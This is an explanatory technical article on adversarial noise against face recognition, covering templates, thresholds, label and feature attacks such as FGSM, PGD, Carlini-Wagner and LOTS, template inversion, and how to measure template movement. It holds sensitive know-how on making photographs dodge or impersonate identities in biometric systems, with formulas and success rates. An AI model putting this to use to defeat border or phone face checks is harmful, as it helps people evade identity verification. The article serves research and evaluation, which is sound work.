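# Adversarial Noise in Face Recognition: How Perturbations Change Face Templates and What Decoded Images Show

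## Templates, adversarial noise and template inversion

Face recognition systems automatically compare photographs of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use face recognition to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search galleries of mugshots. Verification compares one photograph with one stored photograph, while identification searches a whole gallery for the closest face. For both tasks, current systems use a neural network to convert each photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a template (or "embedding" in many papers), and then compare the templates instead of the photographs.

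Small, calculated changes to a photograph's pixels, called adversarial noise, can greatly change the template these networks produce, while a person looking at the photograph still sees the same face. Researchers have also built decoders that produce a face image from the template alone. The two can be combined in an experiment by adding noise to a photograph, computing its template and decoding that template to see whose face comes out.

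### From photograph to decision

Suppose a traveller, Ana, has a passport photograph on file, and a camera at the gate takes a new one that also shows her coat, a wall and part of another passenger. A detector (a separate network, commonly MTCNN or RetinaFace) finds her face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks are close to fixed positions, and cuts away the rest. The crop goes into the backbone, the neural network that computes the template. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels. Its backbone was a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-100, two standard image networks of different depth, and produced a template of 512 numbers.

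Alignment rotates and shrinks any noise on the original photograph along with the face, which changes what an attack can do. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) took 1,000 photographs carrying noise from a standard attack and scored each in two ways. When they simply shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, 54.8% of the files failed to match their owner. When they detected, aligned and cropped the face, as deployed systems do, 24.4% failed to match. Most published work on protecting photographs with such noise skips alignment, so its success rates describe an input that a deployed network would not receive.

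The system next divides the template by its own length. Every template becomes an arrow of length 1, and only its direction matters from then on. To compare templates $a$ and $b$, the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the products:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_i a_i b_i$$

This is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers give a distance instead. For arrows of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(a,b)$, so each measure can be calculated from the other. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) illustrates its system with a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, which is a cosine similarity of 0.45.

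Templates of three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let Ana's passport template be (0.60, 0.80, 0) and her template at the gate be (0.48, 0.64, 0.60). Their similarity is 0.288 + 0.512 + 0 = 0.80. A stranger's template is (0.80, −0.48, −0.36), and its similarity to Ana's passport template is 0.48 − 0.384 − 0 = 0.096. The system accepts two templates as the same person when their similarity reaches the verification threshold, so with a threshold of 0.179 it accepts Ana and rejects the stranger.

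That threshold is a real one, and it comes from a count of errors. The false-accept rate (FAR) at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{pairs of different people with similarity at least }\tau}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

An operator chooses a tolerable false acceptance rate (FAR) and sets the threshold to match. Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered photographs of different people, computed the similarity of all 124,750 pairs and set the threshold so that 1% of the pairs would pass. On aligned crops, the threshold was 0.179 for IR152, 0.271 for IRSE50, 0.288 for MobileFace and 0.467 for a version of FaceNet. On whole photographs, the MobileFace threshold rose to 0.402 because shared backgrounds and framing make strangers' templates more alike. Interpreting a similarity of 0.35 therefore requires knowing the model, the cropping and the FAR.

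A false accept rate (FAR) of one in a hundred is lax for border control. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) used ArcFace distance thresholds of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62 for FARs of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. If that distance is one minus the cosine similarity, as is usual, the thresholds correspond to similarities of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38. NIST, the US standards institute, has used a rate in the same range, three false matches per 100,000 pairs of mugshots.

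A similarity of 0.179 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, and 0.38 to about 68 degrees. Two templates can point in very different directions and still count as the same person, because in 512 dimensions the templates of strangers are mostly close to perpendicular. A match therefore doesn't show that two templates are nearly the same, and much confusion about decoded images comes from assuming it does.

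### How training arranges the templates

The backbone learns to put Ana's photographs in one direction and a stranger's in another because training adjusts it to reduce a quantity called the training loss.

The oldest approach treats recognition as classification. During training an extra layer sits on top of the template, with one column of weights $W_j$ for each person $j$ in the training set. It multiplies the template $t$ by every column, and the softmax loss turns the products into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right person $y$:

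$$L=-\log\frac{e^{W_y^{T}t}}{\sum_j e^{W_j^{T}t}}$$

Engineers usually discard this layer at deployment. Each of its columns stands for a person in the training set, so it almost certainly has no column for Ana. The layer is also large. Deng and colleagues trained on 85,000 people, and at 512 weights per person the layer has about 43 million weights. These take up some 174 megabytes at ordinary precision, compared with 160 megabytes for the whole ResNet-50 beneath it. For testing, the team kept only the network up to the template. Rosberg and colleagues also note that the face networks they attacked have no classifier in practical use.

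After the layer is removed, the system performs a different task from the one it was trained on. Verification needs two photographs of one person to have similar templates. The softmax loss does not directly enforce this, because it only measures how well the classifier separates the training identities.

Schroff and colleagues avoided the classifier altogether. Their triplet loss takes an anchor photograph $x^a$, another photograph $x^p$ of the same person and a photograph $x^n$ of somebody else, and penalises any triplet that breaks

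$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the template of photograph $x$ and $\alpha$ is a margin, 0.2 in their system. The loss acts on the distances that the deployed system will use. Its difficulty is the choice of triplets. Most are too easy to teach the network anything, and always picking the hardest strangers early in training can collapse every template to the same point.

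ArcFace goes back to the classifier and makes its task harder. Deng and colleagues normalised both the template and the columns, so that each product depends only on the angle $\theta_j$ between the template and person $j$'s column. They then added a margin $m$ to the angle for the correct person:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The scale $s$ was 64 and the margin was 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. During training, a template 30 degrees from its own person's column is therefore treated as if it were 59 degrees away, and the loss keeps moving it closer after an ordinary softmax would have stopped. The classifier and its margin are removed at deployment, but the network still clusters each person's templates more tightly.

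Deng and colleagues measured the result on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set, using networks that differed only in their loss function. In this table, a person's centre is the average direction of that person's templates.

| Training loss | Average angle from a photograph to its own person's centre | Average angle from a centre to the nearest other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, normalised | 34.0° | 65.6° |
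| Triplet | 27.4° | 55.9° |
| ArcFace | 28.1° | 66.6° |

The triplet loss packs each person tightly but leaves neighbours closer together. ArcFace gets about the same tightness with more room between people.

They also measured an angle that matters more for adversarial noise, the one between the classifier's weight column for a person and the centre of that person's templates. On the training data, it was 44 degrees under the normalised softmax and 14 degrees under ArcFace. With the softmax network, then, pushing a template towards a person's column is not the same as pushing it towards the templates of that person's photographs.

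All of these losses are also sums over training photographs. Schroff and colleagues stated that they wanted a small distance between photographs of the same person regardless of imaging conditions, and the training data cover conditions such as lighting and pose. Cameras do not produce adversarial noise, so nothing in ordinary training keeps the template from changing when someone adds it.

### Adversarial perturbations

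An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that somebody adds to a photograph $x$ in order to mislead a model. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value:

$$|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every pixel value } i$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colours, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. That is a small change to one pixel, but a 112-by-112 colour crop has 37,632 values. An attacker who knows in which direction each value shifts the output can make the small effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

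Any claim about an attack has to include its budget. In one test on 300 photographs, using the same attack throughout and no alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that 3.2% escaped a match at 8/255, 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. The budget limits only the numerical change in pixel values. Noise gets easier to see as $\varepsilon$ grows, but a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee that nobody notices it.

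Attackers aim for either dodging or impersonation. In dodging, a perturbed photograph of Ana fails to match her because its similarity to her stored template drops below the threshold. In impersonation, the photograph matches somebody else because its similarity to that person's template reaches or exceeds the threshold. The person in the photograph is the source, and the person being impersonated is the target. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, call dodging "obfuscation", and other authors use other names.

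A perturbed photograph can impersonate a target without dodging, meaning that it matches the target but still matches the source. For example, if the source and target templates are at right angles, a template halfway between them is 45 degrees from each. Its similarity to both is 0.71, which passes every threshold given above, so the system would accept the photograph as either person. We cannot tell from the match score whether such a template "describes" the target.

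The effect of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically builds the noise on other face networks, hoping it will also work on the target network. Kilany and Mahfouz call this carry-over transferability. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured their escape rates with black-box attacks. They built the noise on three networks and tested it on a fourth, using each of the four as the target in turn. An investigator studying what noise can do to a template would normally start with white-box access, because a failed black-box attack may show only that the noise did not transfer.

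### From template back to picture

Template inversion produces a face image from a template. In *Deep Face Decoder*, Križaj, Plesh and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doing it. Most earlier work treated inversion as a security threat, in which a thief uses a stolen template to make an image that the recognition system will accept, whether or not it resembles the original photograph. Križaj and colleagues wanted to see what information the template holds, so they trained their decoder to reproduce the original photograph as closely as possible.

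Neither aim has a unique answer. The ArcFace backbone maps 37,632 pixel values to 512 numbers, so there are at least 37,120 independent ways to change the pixels of any photograph that, to a first approximation, leave its template unchanged. Most of these changes are meaningless grain. Training deliberately adds meaningful ones, because a good recognition network gives Ana nearly the same template when she turns her head, smiles or steps into the shade. A decoder that receives this template has to draw some pose, expression and lighting. Where the template does not determine them, the decoder generally takes them from the faces it was trained on.

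However, the networks do not discard all information unrelated to identity. Križaj and colleagues cite earlier studies that predicted other attributes from face templates, even though the training losses did not reward the networks for keeping those attributes. A smile in a decoded image may come from the template or from the decoder, and it is impossible to tell which from the image alone.

Template inversion is ambiguous because very different pictures can have nearly the same template, while adversarial noise works because nearly identical pictures can have very different templates. A decoder given the template of an attacked photograph faces both problems, and that template may lie in a region where no ordinary photograph's template would.

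When barely visible noise changes a recognition result, does the template now describe another face, and would an image decoded from it show that face? The template might have moved most of the way to the target. It might have moved just far enough to come within a threshold of 80 degrees from the target, and still resemble the source. Or it might have hardly moved, while the output of a classifier on top of it changed. Published results seem to conflict on which of these happens. The experiments also differ in whether researchers aimed the noise at the template or at the classifier's label.

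## Choosing what the perturbation attacks: the class label or the template

An attack algorithm searches for noise that raises or lowers one number, which the investigator chooses. In a label attack, that number is the loss of the classifier that takes the template as input during training. In a feature attack, it is usually the distance between the template and a chosen vector. The standard algorithms began as attacks on classifiers, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) review them in that role in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Face-recognition researchers also use them on templates, under the same names. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) used an ArcFace network to build ten kinds of attack, and most of the names come from the classifier literature. A "PGD attack" on a face network may therefore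 be either kind, and the reader has to check the loss to tell which.

### Label attacks: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

These algorithms need the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes. With white-box access, ordinary training software computes it in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to look for the noise that raises the loss most within the budget:

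$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $y$ is the photograph's correct label. They approximated the loss near $x$ by a straight line. For a straight line, the best solution is to change every pixel value by the whole budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). To steer the classifier towards a chosen label $y_t$, the attacker computes the loss for $y_t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. If a linear function has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the step changes its output by $\varepsilon mn$. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, changing pixel values by the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

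FGSM is a quick test of whether a given budget can change a label. A failure means little, because the loss of a deep network is curved and one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi$ clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures of digits and small objects. For each picture, the final losses were nearly the same, but the solutions were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. A single run therefore gives a good estimate of how far PGD can raise the loss, but another run may raise it as much with very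 different noise. Two runs with equal loss could also produce different templates, so studies of the template should repeat the attack from several starting points.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the largest effect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the effect and looked for the smallest noise. Their best-known attack minimises

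$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i-Z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for person $i$ before the softmax, and $t$ is the target. The second term falls as the target's score catches up with the highest of the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner normally set $\kappa$ to zero, so any lead would do. They wrote each pixel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which always stays in the valid range, adjusted $w$ with a standard optimiser called Adam, and searched for the smallest $c$ that still changed the label.

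Carlini and Wagner also tried six alternatives to the second term. The softmax loss, which FGSM and PGD normally use, did worst. It is almost flat around a confidently classified picture and steep near the boundary with another class, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search. The Carlini-Wagner attack is the right choice for finding the least noise that changes a label, because it minimizes the size of the noise instead of taking a limit $\varepsilon$ in advance.

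Each of these attacks needs a label, and Ana doesn't have one because she was not in the training set. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng (2019) labelled their test photographs by running them through the training classifier and using whatever identity it predicted. Ana's photograph would get the label of some celebrity in the training set. A label attack on it would measure how easily noise replaces that celebrity with another one, whereas a border gate has to check whether two photographs show the same person.

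### How little a template has to move to change a label

The classifier receives only the template, so noise that changes the label must also move the template. The dispute over whether noise changes "the template or the classifier" is therefore about how far the template moves, which may be very little with a modern softmax.

Take a classifier for two people that uses normalised columns and a scale of 64, as ArcFace does. A photograph's template has a cosine of 0.45 with the source's column and 0.40 with the target's. The probability of the source is

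$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-64(0.45-0.40)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.2}}\approx 0.96$$

If noise changes the two cosines to 0.41 and 0.44, the target leads by 0.03 and the label flips. The classifier is fairly confident in the new label, giving it a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.92})\approx0.87$.

If the two columns are at right angles, the cosines are simply the template's coordinates along two axes. One has fallen by 0.04 and the other has risen by 0.04. The rest of the template has to lengthen slightly, from 0.798 to 0.799, to keep the total length at 1, and that can be ignored. The displacement is

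$$\sqrt{0.04^2+0.04^2}\approx0.057$$

The squared distance between the clean template and the attacked one is 0.0032, so their cosine is $1-0.0032/2\approx0.998$, which corresponds to an angle of about 3 degrees. The two photographs would still match as the same person, by a wide margin, at every verification threshold in the previous section.

The scale causes this by turning a cosine difference of a few hundredths into a score difference of several units, which the softmax then converts to near certainty. A cosine lead of 0.1 already gives a probability of 99.8%.

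These are the smallest movements that could produce the flip, and a real attack may move the template much further. For the two-person classifier, the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the template is

$$\nabla_t L=64\,p_s\,(W_s-W_t)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of the source. As the target gains the upper hand, $p_s$ shrinks and so does the gradient. But PGD keeps only the signs of the pixel gradients and throws away their size, so it can go on pushing the template towards the target's column long after the label has flipped. Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa=0$ stops pushing at the boundary. An investigator who wants to see a changed face in a decoded image would do badly to choose it, at least with that setting.

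### Feature attacks

A feature attack needs no classifier. The investigator picks a vector $v$, such as the template of a photograph of the target, and looks for noise that solves

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-v\big\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the template of photograph $x$. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark covering fifteen openly trained face networks, obtained such attacks by putting the template distance in place of the classifier's loss. In its iterative form the update becomes

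$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\|f(x^{k})-v\|^2\big)\Big)$$

For impersonation, the minus sign moves the template towards $v$. For dodging, $v$ is the template of another photograph of the source, and a plus sign moves the template away from it. Zhong and Deng's 2019 paper has a plus where impersonation needs a minus, so the sign is worth checking before copying a formula.

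Another problem with dodging arises when $v$ is the clean template of the photograph under attack. The distance then starts at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives FGSM no direction to follow. A random starting point solves this. So does taking $v$ from a second photograph of the same person, which is what Yang and colleagues did.

The choice between cosine similarity and squared distance hardly matters. For templates of length 1, their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when the algorithm takes signs. Rosberg and colleagues tested both objectives in their attacks on an anonymisation system. When they built the noise on ArcFace, the anonymised face still matched its owner in 20.09% of cases with the cosine objective and 20.04% with the Euclidean one. These figures are averages over their attacks and six recognition networks at a FAR of one in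 a thousand.

With a feature attack, the investigator can find out how close to $v$ the template can get within the budget. An impersonation must bring the template past the verification threshold, which takes much more movement than the label flip did. Suppose the target's template is at right angles to the source's and the threshold is 0.31, which corresponds to Rosberg and colleagues' ArcFace setting for a FAR of one in ten thousand. The template must turn by at least 18 degrees, a displacement of 0.31, which is five and a half times the displacement in the softmax example. For dodging, if Ana's two photographs start with a similarity of 0.80, the template must turn by at least 35 degrees to fall below the threshold.

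| Required result | Smallest turn of the template | Cosine with the clean template |
|---|---|---|
| Target's label draws level (Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$) | 2.0° | 0.999 |
| Target's label reaches 87% | 3.2° | 0.998 |
| Target's score leads by 20 ($\kappa=20$) | 14.8° | 0.967 |
| Template matches a stranger at 0.31 | 18° | 0.951 |
| Template stops matching Ana's other photograph | 35° | 0.818 |

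The thresholds that Yang and colleagues calculated for their fifteen networks correspond to cosines between 0.16 and 0.46, so the smallest turn needed for impersonation would range from 9 to 27 degrees.

At the 18 degrees of the fourth row, the photograph still matches both its owner and the stranger. Because an attack can succeed at impersonation without dodging, *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports separate success rates for the two and proposes a method for raising the dodging rate while maintaining the impersonation rate. For work with decoders, it makes more sense to run a feature attack until the distance to $v$ stops falling than to stop it at the threshold.

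### The LOTS experiment

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared the class label and the template as targets. Most work on adversarial noise at the time dealt with complete classifiers, and they wanted to know whether systems that compare templates were any safer. Sabour and colleagues had already produced images whose internal activations resembled those of other images, but their optimiser was slow. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) does this with plain gradient steps, and researchers later reused it to explain face matches.

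LOTS computes the gradient of half the squared distance between the activations at some layer and a target vector:

$$\eta(x,v)=\nabla_x\Big(\tfrac12\big\|v-f^{(l)}(x)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $f^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, which can be the template layer, the softmax output or any lower layer. The algorithm divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that no pixel value changes by more than 1 in a step, subtracts the result from the photograph and clips the values to the range from 0 to 255. It then rounds a copy to whole numbers and tests whether the copy fools the system. If it doesn't, the algorithm takes another step from the unrounded version, for up to 500 steps in total. Unlike PGD, it keeps the relative sizes of the pixel gradients and has no budget $\varepsilon$.

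Rozsa and colleagues used VGG Face, a network released in 2015 with a dataset of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. They took templates from the layer just below the classifier. They made each person's gallery template by averaging the templates of up to 50 test photographs, and used the remaining test photographs to set thresholds. At a FAR of one in a thousand, the thresholds were 630.46 for Euclidean distance, on templates not scaled to length 1, and 0.1544 for cosine distance.

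They then chose twelve people as sources, six from the dataset and six from outside it, and used one photograph of each. Every source had to impersonate every possible target, which makes 31,458 attempts for each of four attacks. One attack pushed the softmax output towards the target's label. The other three pushed the template towards the target's gallery template. Of these, one stopped when the classifier output the target's name, one when the Euclidean distance fell below its threshold, and one when the cosine distance fell below its threshold.

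The team measured how visible the perturbation was with PASS, a score of the structural similarity between the original and altered photographs after they are aligned. A score of 1 means the two look identical. The PASS column below averages the published scores for the six people outside the dataset.

| System and attack | Success | Average PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, through its softmax output | 98.4% | 0.983 |
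| Classifier, through the template | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Template matching, Euclidean distance | 100% | 0.990 |
| Template matching, cosine distance | 100% | 0.992 |

Attacks on the classifier failed to reach 41 to 45 targets from each source, and they were mostly the same targets each time. Rozsa and colleagues suspected that the classifier already had trouble recognising these people. Attacks on template matching reached every target from every source, with less visible noise. The researchers concluded that template matching was easier to attack than the classifier, and easiest when it used cosine distance, which was the more accurate of the two measures and the more popular in biometrics.

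This result differs from the softmax example, where the label flipped long before the template could have crossed a threshold, because the targets were chosen differently. In the example, the target was the runner-up, only 0.05 behind. In the LOTS experiment, the target could be anybody, and its score had to beat those of 2,621 other people, often including the source. In a verification system, the template only has to come within a fixed distance of the target's, even if it is just as close to several other people's. At a FAR of one in a thousand, an unaltered photograph of a stranger would match two or three of the 2,622 gallery templates.

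The last three attacks in the table follow the same gradient and differ only in when they stop. The template matchers are therefore easier to attack because their stopping test is looser. This doesn't show that the noise moved the template further, and the noise's lower visibility suggests that it moved the template less.

The second attack pushed the template towards the target's average template, and on this network that changed the label in 98.3% of attempts. For anyone decoding templates, it would be more informative to know how often the photographs from the softmax attack also matched the target's gallery template. The published results don't include this, since they report each attack's success only on the system it was built to fool.

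The results also need caution because the attacks were tested on only one network, now old, with white-box access. Rozsa and colleagues expected their results to hold for other networks but did not test any. They used only twelve hand-picked photographs, and the significance tests' statistical power came mostly from the 2,600 targets. The attacks had no pixel budget and could take up to 500 steps, so a success rate near 100% is not very surprising, and the PASS scores are the main evidence.

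### Networks trained with a margin

Zhong and Deng (2019) ran part of that test. They trained three ResNet-50 networks with the ArcFace loss on different datasets, and used all 13,233 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild as sources against five targets. A feature attack succeeded if the altered photograph's template matched the target's at the threshold for a FAR of one in a thousand. A label attack succeeded if the classifier used in training gave the altered photograph and the target's photograph the same label.

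| Training set | Identities | Feature attack, one step, ε = 10 | Feature attack, iterative, ε = 5 | Label attack, iterative, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MS1M | 85,164 | 99.8% | 100% | 69.2% |

So the margin gave no protection against white-box feature attacks. In about six steps, and without changing any pixel value by more than 5, the feature attack could make practically any face impersonate any of the five targets. The label attack had twice the budget but did no better, and did a good deal worse on the network with 85,164 identities. The direction of this difference agrees with the LOTS result, though here too the two columns use different tests of success.

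The difference grew when Zhong and Deng fine-tuned the networks to resist attack by penalising attacked templates that came too close to the target's. On the MS1M network, the success rate of the iterative label attack fell from 69.2% to 0.0%. The iterative feature attack with the same budget still succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so testing with label attacks alone would not have revealed this weakness.

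Yang and colleagues, who tested a wider set of networks, similarly found that the margin losses ArcFace and CosFace did not make networks substantially more robust, and that the architecture of the backbone mattered more than the loss. Black-box feature attacks also work on networks trained with these losses. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) built noise on one network and tested it on others that differed only in their training loss. With a basic iterative feature attack, noise built on a softmax network produced a match on the ArcFace network in 24.4% of cases, and noise built on the ArcFace network produced a match on the softmax network in 6.4%. After they added momentum, random changes to the image and random dropping of parts of the network during the attack, the match rate was at least 82% for every pairing of softmax,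 triplet, CosFace and ArcFace networks.

The same paper has the closest thing to a fair comparison of label and feature attacks, because Zhong and Deng measured both by the template. They took 10,000 pairs of different people and four softmax-trained networks, built noise on each network with a budget of 10, and counted how often the altered photograph's template matched the target's on each of the other three. The iterative label attack produced a match in 11% of cases on average over the twelve network pairings, compared with 28% for the iterative feature attack, which had the higher rate in every pairing.

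But 11% is still about a hundred times the false-accept rate of one in a thousand used to set the thresholds, and in the best pairing the label attack reached 32%. At least some label attacks therefore move the template far enough towards the target to produce a match on a network that the attacker did not use. The softmax example shows that the movement can also be very small, so a flipped label alone is very little evidence of where the template has moved.

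## Measuring how far the template moves

To find out where noise has moved a template, an investigator has to compare the templates computed before and after the attack. It helps to know beforehand how far a given amount of noise could move the template.

### Estimating the movement from the gradient

Put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. For a small enough perturbation $\delta$, the template changes almost in a straight line:

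$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row for each of the 512 template numbers and one column for each of the 37,632 pixel values in a 112-by-112 crop. Each entry is the rate at which one template number changes with one pixel value. The table has about 19 million entries, but standard software can multiply $J$ by a particular $\delta$ without writing them out, using little more computation than running the network.

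Most questions about an attack concern a single number, such as the similarity $s(x)=\cos(f(x),v)$ to a target's template $v$. If $g$ is the gradient of that similarity, then

$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

A sign-gradient step sets $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which makes every term in the sum positive. The predicted change is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

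where $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values, is the gradient's L1 norm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the mean absolute gradient is 0.0005. Changing one pixel value by the whole budget of 0.0314 then changes the similarity by about 0.000016 on average. Changing all 37,632 values by that amount, each in the direction that increases the similarity, raises it by 0.0314 × 37,632 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.59. A stranger's photograph that started at 0.10 would end at 0.69.

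If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, or about 0.003 if all the gradients have the same size. The sign-gradient step produces a change 194 times this standard deviation, where 194 is the square root of 37,632. Real gradients vary in size, which narrows the gap a little. If they follow a normal distribution with the same mean absolute value, the standard deviation is 0.0038 and the factor is about 155.

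*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives a general rule for linear classifiers. If an attacker chooses the best noise within $m$ randomly picked directions out of $d$, that noise must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best unrestricted noise to change the label. With one random direction, the factor is again 194. With 1% of the directions it is only 10, so noise that is mostly random can still work far better than completely random noise.

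The number of input values, $d$, also affects comparisons between networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that the vulnerability of common networks grows as $\sqrt{d}$ before training, so a network that takes 224-by-224 crops starts out about twice as sensitive as one that takes 112-by-112 crops. The paper also found that some dependence on $d$ remains after training, so equal perturbation budgets do not test the two networks quite equally.

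*Envisage* (2026), which describes a tool for previewing the results of nose surgery, measured the effect of random noise on ArcFace by adding Gaussian noise of five strengths to a masked region in 51 photographs. The median cosine shift was six millionths per unit of noise length, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If that ratio held for a whole 112-by-112 crop, coin-toss noise of strength 8 would shift the cosine by about 0.009, the same order of magnitude as in the invented example. The paper's table labels the result a cosine shift, but its formula gives the distance between two templates, which is a different quantity. Random noise hardly moves the template on either reading.

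*Envisage* then uses the 95th percentile of these ratios as an upper bound on how far any edit inside the mask could move the template. Random samples can't establish that bound, because probably none of the 255 came close to the direction that computing a gradient would give directly.

Similarity to the photograph's own clean template needs separate treatment. Its gradient starts at zero, as in the dodging attacks of the previous section, which leaves only a squared term. For templates of length 1,

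$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\approx 1-\tfrac12\|J\delta\|^2$$

Displacing the template by 0.1 lowers its cosine similarity to the clean template by 0.005, and displacing it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.02. While the noise is weak, doubling it doubles the change in similarity to the target but quadruples the drop in similarity to the clean template. A template can therefore have a cosine of 0.99 to the clean template and still have moved enough to meaningfully change its similarity to the target.

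The same squared term gives the average effect of random noise. If each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared displacement is about $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J$. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) derives a lower bound on this displacement by subtracting a curvature correction that grows as $\sigma^4$ from the same expression.

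That average doesn't show how uneven the Jacobian is. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) computed the singular values of $J$ for a general image network, which are the factors by which $J$ stretches different patterns of noise, and found that a few were much larger than the rest. Random noise is spread over all the patterns, while an optimised attack can concentrate on the few that the network stretches most.

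### Where the straight line fails

Doubling the budget in the worked example to 16/255 raises the predicted change to 1.18, which would take the stranger's similarity from 0.10 to 1.28. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the estimate must become inaccurate at some budget below 16/255.

One extra run of the network shows how badly it has broken down at a given budget. The investigator computes the real similarity after the step and takes the difference from the prediction:

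$$\xi=\Big|\,s(x+\delta)-s(x)-\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big|$$

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calculates this error for sign-gradient steps, using the classifier's loss instead of the similarity. If the linear prediction is a rise of 0.59 and the similarity actually rises by 0.30, the prediction is almost twice the actual rise.

The first-order estimate can also fall far short. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) bounds the change in the loss by the first-order term plus the estimate's largest error anywhere within the budget. In its experiments, a network trained to resist one-step attacks at 8/255 classified 84.42% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0.0% under a stronger attack. Its loss surface had become highly curved, which makes the error large. Training against four-step attacks raised accuracy under the stronger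 attack to 45.91%. On a network like the first, a small gradient at the photograph doesn't guarantee that an attack with several steps will have little effect.

The accuracy of the linear estimate depends on how the network was trained and on the size of the noise. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the linearity error over 10,000 ImageNet images at 4/255 and found it about a hundred times smaller in networks trained for robustness than in an ordinary one. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) moved away from an image along the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, and found that for long steps the output changed much less per unit of noise than it did at the start. All these tests used networks for general images, and most measured the loss, so for a face template it is safest to use the gradient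 as an estimate and then compute the attacked template.

### What to record

For each attacked photograph, the investigator should record the template's cosine similarity to the clean template and to the target's template, along with its length before normalisation. The investigator also needs the same measurements for ordinary photographs of the same person to tell whether a movement is large.

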